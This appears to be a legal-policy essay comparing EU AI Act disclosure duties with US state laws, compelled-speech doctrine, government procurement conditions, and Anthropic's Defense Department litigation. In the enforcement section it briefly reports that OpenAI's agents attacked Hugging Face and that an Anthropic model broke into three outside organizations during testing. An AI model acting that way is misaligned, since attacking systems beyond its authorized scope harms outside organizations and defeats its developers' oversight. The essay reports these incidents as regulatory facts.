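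The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, meaning developers that place such models on the EU market. According to guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, the duties apply regardless of where the developer is headquartered. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office.

Article 53 covers all providers. According to the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

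- write technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested and how it scored, and give it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office

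In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) describe the principle behind this division, which is that more sensitive information goes to a narrower audience. Developers of open-source models owe only the copyright policy and the public summary, unless a model poses "systemic risk".

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires providers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model from cyberattack. Article 55 is therefore partly a rule of conduct,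 whereas SB 53 holds a developer only to its own plan.

### The Code of Practice

These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a voluntary code that describes one way to comply. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk.

A developer that follows the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) writes a safety framework explaining how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The framework must cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each model, the developer also sends the AI Office a report with its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking the model is safe enough to release. Deadlines for incident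 reports range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral have signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign and complained that the Code restricts innovation, but the Act still binds the company (Euronews, 2025).

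| Becomes public | Goes to the AI Office in confidence |
|---|---|
| Summary of training content, including the websites that supplied the most data | Technical documentation, on request |
| Summary of the safety framework, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full safety framework |
| Summary of each model report, on the same condition | The full model report |
| No incident reports | Reports of serious incidents |

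The Code of Practice recommends, but does not require, that developers publish their technical documentation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The Act's confidentiality rules cover whatever the AI Office receives. Officials must protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary information, and delete it once they no longer need it, but they may still issue warnings (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*).

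The EU collects more AI safety information than California does but makes less public. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish the safety framework itself, apart from redactions, and its disclosure duties don't depend on whether publication would help with systemic risk. The AI Act also has no equivalent of Illinois's public audit summaries.

The EU requires more detail about training data than California's AB 2013 does. Developers have responded to the California law with broad categories of sources, but the EU template makes them list the websites they took the most data from, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

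European law therefore substitutes best for the American laws that are less likely to need replacing. It duplicates AB 2013, which has a good chance of surviving in court anyway, and adds least on published risk assessments, which are among the duties US judges are most likely to strike down.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. In September, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even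 recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the EU passed in 2026, left these duties largely unchanged. It postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but the official text of Article 53, updated to July 27, 2026, shows no amendments. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that legislators kept the August 2026 enforcement date although industry had asked for more time.

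The Commission used its powers quickly. On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic came under particular scrutiny after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organizations during testing. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission has since asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.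 The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' best defense is that the Act may not apply. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. The text supports both readings. One narrow way to reconcile them is to say that the duty begins once a model is on the market but also covers how the company built it. Models that are never released would still be exempt.

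If the companies win this dispute, the EU will have little power to ask about models in testing or in internal use. Americans who hope to rely on European law would then have no European equivalent to SB 53's requirement for confidential summaries on internal use, which is among the American duties most exposed to strict scrutiny.

The Hugging Face attack also tests how much the public gains from confidential reports. California concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier story that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. European law may therefore have produced a report where California's did not. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a leading member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack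 from a company blog post. Whether the notification or the blog post came first, the public did not learn of the attack from a confidential report to the EU.

### The argument for relying on Europe

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, coined the phrase "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt European rules worldwide because running two systems costs more than running one. Applied to AI, the argument is that developers want European customers, so they must publish what the AI Act requires. They have no reason to write a second, less informative document for everyone else. They post one document online in English, and Americans can read it even though no American law requires it.

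xAI shows that this can work. The company is fighting AB 2013 in US courts, yet it has published summaries for Europe, including one for its Grok 4.5 model. Publishing under a foreign law doesn't waive a constitutional right at home. But a fact in a public summary is no longer a trade secret, so each European disclosure leaves xAI with less to protect from California.

The argument depends on the documents being informative. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of AIAL, an AI accountability lab in Dublin, found 80 public summaries and graded 64 of them for transparency and usefulness. The summaries for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Google's did slightly better. The lab found no summary for 46 models that it thinks need one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

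The lab graded the summaries by its own method, which gives weight to whether copyright holders can use them to enforce their rights. A customer choosing a chatbot may need less information. Pleias, a small French developer, got the top grade on both measures, which shows that a good summary is possible, although it trains on openly licensed data and so has little reason to withhold details. Meta's grades are about the same as Anthropic's, which suggests that signing the Code makes little difference to what a company reveals about its data.

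The template is part of the problem. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, it lets providers withhold commercially sensitive detail, and providers don't have to tell a website's owner whether they copied the site. Enforcement may improve the worst summaries, which the AI Office is now investigating. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, researchers and advocacy groups warn that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves.

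### Withheld models and American pressure

A developer can avoid the duties by not selling a model in Europe. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it kept versions of its Llama models that could process images out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Few companies would give up the European market to avoid writing a training data summary. They are more likely to delay a European release, which would also hurt American readers of the disclosures. Outsiders may not know which models the duties cover. Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

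American officials may also press the EU to relax its rules. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four other people from the United States, accusing them of pushing American platforms to censor speech. That dispute was mainly about the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, but *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Trump administration has also criticized the AI Code of Practice.

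The charge of censorship makes little sense against a requirement to list websites. It is more serious against Article 55 of the AI Act, because systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole" and the Code covers harmful manipulation. A developer could reduce those risks by changing what its model tells users everywhere. Someone who thinks California's child-safety law turned companies into censors would have a similar complaint about Article 55, but no American court could hear it.

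If the EU dropped its disclosure duties, perhaps in return for lower tariffs, Americans would lose the information and have no vote on the decision. They also can't sue under the AI Act in US courts. The AI Office accepts complaints from any person or company, but it decides what to do with them.

Americans have an indirect remedy once a document is public, because American law on deception can then apply to it. For example, SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might cover a false claim in a developer's European summary. Article 78 also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees confidentiality. A US agency that wanted a model report could get it that way without compelling anyone to speak. A state that sought its own agreement, though, would face questions about the constitutional limits on states'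 dealings with foreign powers.

### Why European law tolerates these duties

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information, in Article 11 and recognizes the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. Companies can invoke both. Article 52 allows a law to limit either freedom if the law respects the essence of the right, serves a recognized public interest, and is necessary and proportionate.

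The Court of Justice of the EU applied this approach in Neptune Distribution (2015), where EU rules prevented a French company from advertising its mineral water as low in salt. The Court accepted that freedom of expression covers labels and advertisements but upheld the rules to protect consumers' health. The Court gives legislatures even more room on economic matters. In Sky Österreich (2013), it let the EU require a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to share short extracts with its rivals for almost no payment, because the freedom to conduct a business can be subject to "a broad range of interventions".

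Germany's Constitutional Court went further in 1997, holding that cigarette warnings did not interfere with the manufacturers' freedom of expression at all, since the packs made clear that the warnings came from the government. It treated them as a limit on how the companies ran their business. The Ninth Circuit reached nearly the opposite result on a glyphosate warning, even though it carried California's name.

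Proportionality resembles Central Hudson more than strict scrutiny. The main difference from American law is that under NIFLA judges start from strict scrutiny, while a European judge asks from the outset whether the benefit justifies the burden. California would probably have won some of its cases under the European test, perhaps including the one on climate risk reports.

European courts sometimes strike down disclosure rules. In 2022 the Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' real owners, because of the owners' privacy, but it left in place the duty to report those owners. Companies in Europe also fight disclosure by claiming trade secrets, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes those claims as a real obstacle to enforcing the AI Act. No Charter challenge to Article 53 or 55 of the Act appears to have reached the Court of Justice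 yet.

### Posting in California what a company filed in Brussels

Suppose a US state required any developer that has given the EU a document about an AI model to post the same document on its American website. Would that be compelled speech, even though the state neither wrote the document nor chose its topics?

A state law requiring developers to link to the training data summary they already publish under EU law would still compel speech, but it would hardly be worth challenging in court, since developers would only have to add a link. The state would gain almost nothing from the law because its residents can already read the European copy, and a judge applying Central Hudson might ask what purpose the law serves. The state could instead post the link on its own website.

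The full model report is a harder case, because the developer gave it to a regulator in confidence. The state could argue that the law demands no new opinion, since the developer has already assessed in writing how dangerous its model is. On this argument, the law wouldn't force the developer to profess a belief it doesn't hold, which was the objection in Barnette. The state could also cite a long-standing practice in securities law, which requires foreign companies listed in the United States to give the SEC important information that they have to publish at home.

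But that precedent covers information that is already public. The developer would argue that the First Amendment protects its choice of audience as well as its words, and that it wrote the report only because European law required it. A judge who follows X Corp. would probably agree that forcing a company to publish its private judgments about danger calls for strict scrutiny. The state could then lose because asking for a confidential copy would be less restrictive.

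A duty to give the state a confidential copy of a developer's EU report would be easier to defend than SB 53's requirement for internal-use summaries. In NetChoice, the Ninth Circuit objected to making businesses form opinions about harmful content and act on them, and handing over an existing report requires neither. But the state would still rely on the EU to ask the right questions, and it would learn nothing from a developer that stayed out of Europe. Every developer would also have a new reason to write its EU reports more cautiously.

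## Disclosure as a condition of government contracts and funding

Even if a state could not force every AI developer to disclose its test results, it could still refuse to buy from developers that keep them secret. Any large customer can do the same. For example, a hospital choosing a medical model would ask how often the model gets doses wrong. A vendor that refused to answer would lose the sale, but this would not be censorship.

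Governments have more room to abuse this power than hospitals do, because they can use money to obtain what they could not lawfully order. An unconstitutional condition is a condition on a government benefit that the Constitution forbids because it requires the recipient to give up a right the government could not take directly. For example, a city could not give contracts only to companies that promised never to criticize the mayor. Four Supreme Court decisions set most of the limits on such conditions.

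### From Rust to Alliance for Open Society

In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Supreme Court upheld, 5–4, rules for federally funded family planning projects. The rules barred the projects from counseling patients about abortion or referring them for one, and required the projects to give pregnant patients a list of prenatal care providers. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that government may pay for one activity without paying for the alternative. A clinic could still discuss abortion in a separate project funded with other money.

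Keen Umbehr, a Kansas trash hauler, lost his county contract after publicly criticizing the county board. In Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr (1996), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, much as it protects public employees. But judges still weigh the contractor's speech on public matters against the government's interest in running its services well. The Court left open whether a company bidding for its first contract can sue.

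Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006) arose because many law schools restricted military recruiters to protest the military's exclusion of openly gay people. Congress cut off federal funds to universities that gave those recruiters worse access than other employers. All eight participating justices upheld the law. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that Congress could have ordered the schools to admit recruiters, so it could also make access a condition of funding. Schools had to send emails for the Army if they sent them for law firms, and Roberts accepted that this was compelled speech. But he considered a notice giving a room and a time very different from the compulsory pledge in Barnette, and incidental to a rule about conduct.

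In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2013), the Court struck down, 6–2, a condition on federal money to fight AIDS abroad. Congress had offered the money only to groups with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, which some groups feared would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The Court objected that the condition made a group profess a belief in all its work, including work it paid for privately. Using a separate affiliate would not have solved the problem, since a group can't credibly profess a belief while its affiliate denies it. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the government was only choosing partners that shared its aims.

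Under the resulting test, a condition may define the funded program but may not control speech outside it. Roberts admitted that this line is hard to draw, because a legislature can describe almost any condition as part of the program. Under FAIR, the government may also attach any condition that it could have imposed directly by law. Contract terms therefore add to a state's power over AI disclosure mainly when the state could not compel a statement directly, and then only if the statement concerns what the state is paying for.

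The Court developed this test mainly in cases about grants, and few rulings apply it to disclosure by contractors. In October 2016 a federal trial judge in Texas blocked much of an Obama administration rule that made bidders for larger federal contracts report their labor law violations. The judge thought the rule probably compelled speech, partly because companies would have had to publicize accusations that no court had confirmed. A preliminary ruling by one trial judge is weak authority, but it shows that selling to the government doesn't automatically defeat a compelled-speech claim.

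### What vendors must give federal agencies

The most detailed federal terms now in force come from an executive order of July 2025 titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires that large language models bought by agencies be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies how to apply the order in a memorandum of December 11, 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to request at least four things from a vendor:

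- the acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses of the model
- model, system or data cards, which often summarize the training process, identified risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, including the model's system prompts (standing instructions on how to respond), the kinds of output its safety filters block, and the results of bias tests. It can also ask about any change made to comply with another government's rules, which would cover changes made for California or the EU. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

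These requests fit the program-scope test well, because they concern the model an agency is about to buy. Large developers already write most of the four basic items for customers. Some of the further items resemble the content moderation reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in X Corp., and a law that made every developer explain its filters could face strict scrutiny in that circuit. But an agency that plans to put a chatbot on a public website has an ordinary buyer's reason to ask what the chatbot will refuse to discuss.

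The neutrality requirement raises a harder question than the documents do. Rust supports letting an agency control what its own chatbot tells the public. But a developer that sells the same model to everyone might have to change it for its other customers too. The memorandum partly avoids this problem by letting agencies consider tools such as customizable instructions, which can change a model's answers for one customer. A large developer can also build a separate government version, as a clinic in Rust could run a separate project, but a small developer may not be able to afford that.

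Vought tells agencies to identify the relevant terms as "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. That wording could also help the government sue under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages against contractors that knowingly make false claims for payment. On a large contract, a false statement to an agency could cost a developer far more than a violation of SB 53.

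The policy has large gaps. It exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable. It also doesn't require agencies to apply it to models they get under a free open-source license. Agencies often buy through resellers, and OMB acknowledges in the memorandum that what they learn in those cases depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Enforcement may also be uneven. According to a Lawfare article, a coalition of civil society groups warned OMB that buying xAI's Grok violates the administration's own neutrality order.

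Two OMB memoranda from April 2025 cover more ordinary risks. M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI and assess its effects before using it. M-25-22, on purchasing, directs agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. Under that memo, agencies should also consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features to a product already under contract.

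### GSA's draft clause and California's form

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs a purchasing program that many agencies use, so its standard terms can reach many vendors at once. On March 6, 2026, it published a draft clause that would have required contractors to disclose any AI system they used in performing a contract. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) lists this as the first of six core obligations. The clause would also have overridden a seller's own commercial terms on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

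GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to April 3. In June, GSA proposed a revised version covering contractors that process government data through large language models. The revised clause was still a proposal on July 20, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) predicts that even the revised clause will impose substantial obligations, including some on intellectual property.

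California asks bidders for state contracts to report whether their product or service includes generative AI. If it does, they fill in a factsheet about the model, and an agency can disqualify a bidder that omits the form. The requirement stems from a 2023 executive order by Governor Newsom. Like the federal requests, it concerns what the state is buying, so it should be much easier to defend than SB 53's published risk assessments.

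### Two clauses in one contract

Suppose a state agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about unemployment benefits. The first clause in the contract requires the vendor to give the agency test results for the model it is selling, including how often it gives wrong answers and how often outsiders can trick it into revealing private data. The second clause requires the vendor to publish a statement of the severe risks posed by every model it has built, including models it sells only to private companies or uses only internally.

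The first clause should easily survive a compelled-speech challenge. The agency needs the results to decide whether to buy, and the vendor gives them only to the agency. A vendor that objects can sell to someone else and say whatever it likes about its other products.

With the second clause, the state would be using a benefits contract to obtain statements about models it isn't buying. The vendor would have to publish its judgments and, as in Alliance for Open Society, couldn't confine them to its work for the government. The state could still argue under FAIR that the clause is valid because it could require the same statements by law. But the requirement would then have to pass the same tests as a law, so using a contract would give the state no advantage.

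Some clauses fall in between:

| Clause | Connection to the purchase | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agency test results for the model it buys | Direct | Valid |
| Publish those test results | Direct, but for a wider audience | Probably valid for facts; less certain for judgments |
| Tell the agency about security breaches at the company | Depends on whether a breach could affect the agency | Probably valid if the systems overlap |
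| Publish risk statements about all models | Little or none | Same test as a law that applies to everyone |

The state could try to strengthen the second clause by redefining its program as "buying from responsible AI companies", but a new definition alone would not be enough. If it were, the groups in Alliance for Open Society would have lost. Governments do examine a bidder's general record, and large federal contractors, for example, must report criminal convictions connected with their public contracts. But a conviction is a fact that bears on whether to trust the company with public money, while an opinion about a model the agency will never use is much less relevant to the purchase.

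Federal preemption also limits states. In Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould (1986), the Supreme Court struck down Wisconsin's rule against buying from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to regulate a field that Congress had reserved for federal law. If Congress overrode state AI laws, the second clause would look much like Wisconsin's rule, though the first would still look like an ordinary purchasing term.

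### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The government may refuse to buy from a company but may not punish it for its speech. That rule is hard to apply to Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, because the company refused a contract term and publicly criticized that term at the same time.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Defense Department asked for a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using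 Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each statute in a separate court, and the results conflict.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she accepted that the department may choose its AI vendor. She reasoned that Umbehr's balancing test applies when a government ends or refuses a contract, but that a ban on unrelated business between private companies is an exercise of sovereign power. She added that Anthropic would win under the balancing test too. The department had said in a memorandum that the company's risk level rose partly because of its "increasingly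 hostile manner through the press", and the usage restrictions had caused no such alarm in the previous two years.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government under the second statute, a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. "The nub of this dispute was contractual", he wrote in his opinion, which is excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He noted that the department kept negotiating after Amodei published an article in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and that it acted only when the talks failed.

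The timing can't show whether the refusal or the criticism motivated the department, because Amodei's statement of February 26 contained both. Katsas's point about the January article is good evidence that criticism alone did not provoke the department. Lin's evidence is stronger on why the government did more than end a contract. Anthropic's refusal to allow autonomous weapons explains why the department would stop buying Claude, but not why a company that makes boots for the Army could not use Claude to run its online store. The order Katsas reviewed was narrower, since it excluded Claude only from the department's own supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute's narrower definition.

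Commentators also disagree about whether this was a speech case. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that punishing a company for refusing to participate is not automatically retaliation for speech, but treats the officials' insults about "sanctimonious rhetoric" as evidence that speech was part of the reason. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military buyer faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a sound reason to change vendors, and Lin allowed the military to do so.

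Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit without reaching the free speech claim. She read the 2018 law as covering sabotage and deception, but not contract limits that a company states openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being treated as a national security threat. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, fears in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the law has become a way to coerce vendors.

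Under Katsas's reasoning, a vendor dropped for refusing a reporting clause would struggle to show retaliation, but it could still argue that the clause itself was an unconstitutional condition. A supply chain designation would be harder to justify against such a vendor, because the majority relied on Anthropic's ability to change how Claude works, and withholding a report does not change the product.

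The dispute could also make vendors less candid. Anthropic told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is the kind of judgment a good risk report contains. In Lin's case, 38 people working on AI warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. That is a prediction, but a vendor that expects its biggest customer to punish it for disclosing problems has a reason to disclose fewer of them.

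On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court doesn't appear to have decided by early December. Meanwhile, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

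### Who depends on public money

The largest developers can afford to lose a government contract. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Defense Department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of bans would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because many of its private customers also work for the department. A big developer can therefore ignore a threat to buy elsewhere, which a government may clearly make. Lin found the more damaging threat, the full set of bans, unconstitutional.

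Smaller vendors that sell mainly to governments have less choice about accepting disclosure terms, but many of them build on other companies' models and can't report what the developer won't tell them. The terms don't bind a developer that sells nothing to the government. They also don't normally cover models that a developer uses only internally, since nobody is buying them. Purchasing rules therefore couldn't replace SB 53's confidential summaries about those models.

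Disclosure conditions on subsidies could cover some companies that don't have government contracts. Many states, for example, give data centers tax breaks and could ask for figures on power and water use in return. A demand for a safety framework would be harder to connect to a program for attracting construction.

### What the public sees

Under OMB's memorandum, vendors send their documents to agencies, but no one has to publish them. Some, such as acceptable use policies, are usually public already. The rest may stay secret even if someone requests them under the Freedom of Information Act. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court held that the act's exemption for commercial information covers at least what a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. Agencies could publish their own evaluations of the models they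 buy, but they would evaluate them for office work or public services and might never test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### How quickly the terms can change

Purchasing terms are easier to reverse than statutes. OMB's neutrality memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the director extends it. The April 2025 memoranda replaced two from the Biden administration, one of which was little more than six months old. In 2017, Congress and President Trump repealed the rule on labor violations that the Texas judge had blocked.

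Terms can also change under the same president. The Defense Department accepted Anthropic's two restrictions until late 2025, but in January 2026 Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts. A later administration could keep the neutrality policy's paperwork but change what it measures, for instance by asking for evidence that a model treats racial groups equally. The federal government can even use funding against state disclosure laws. The December 2025 executive order told agencies to consider withholding some grants from states whose AI laws the administration opposes.
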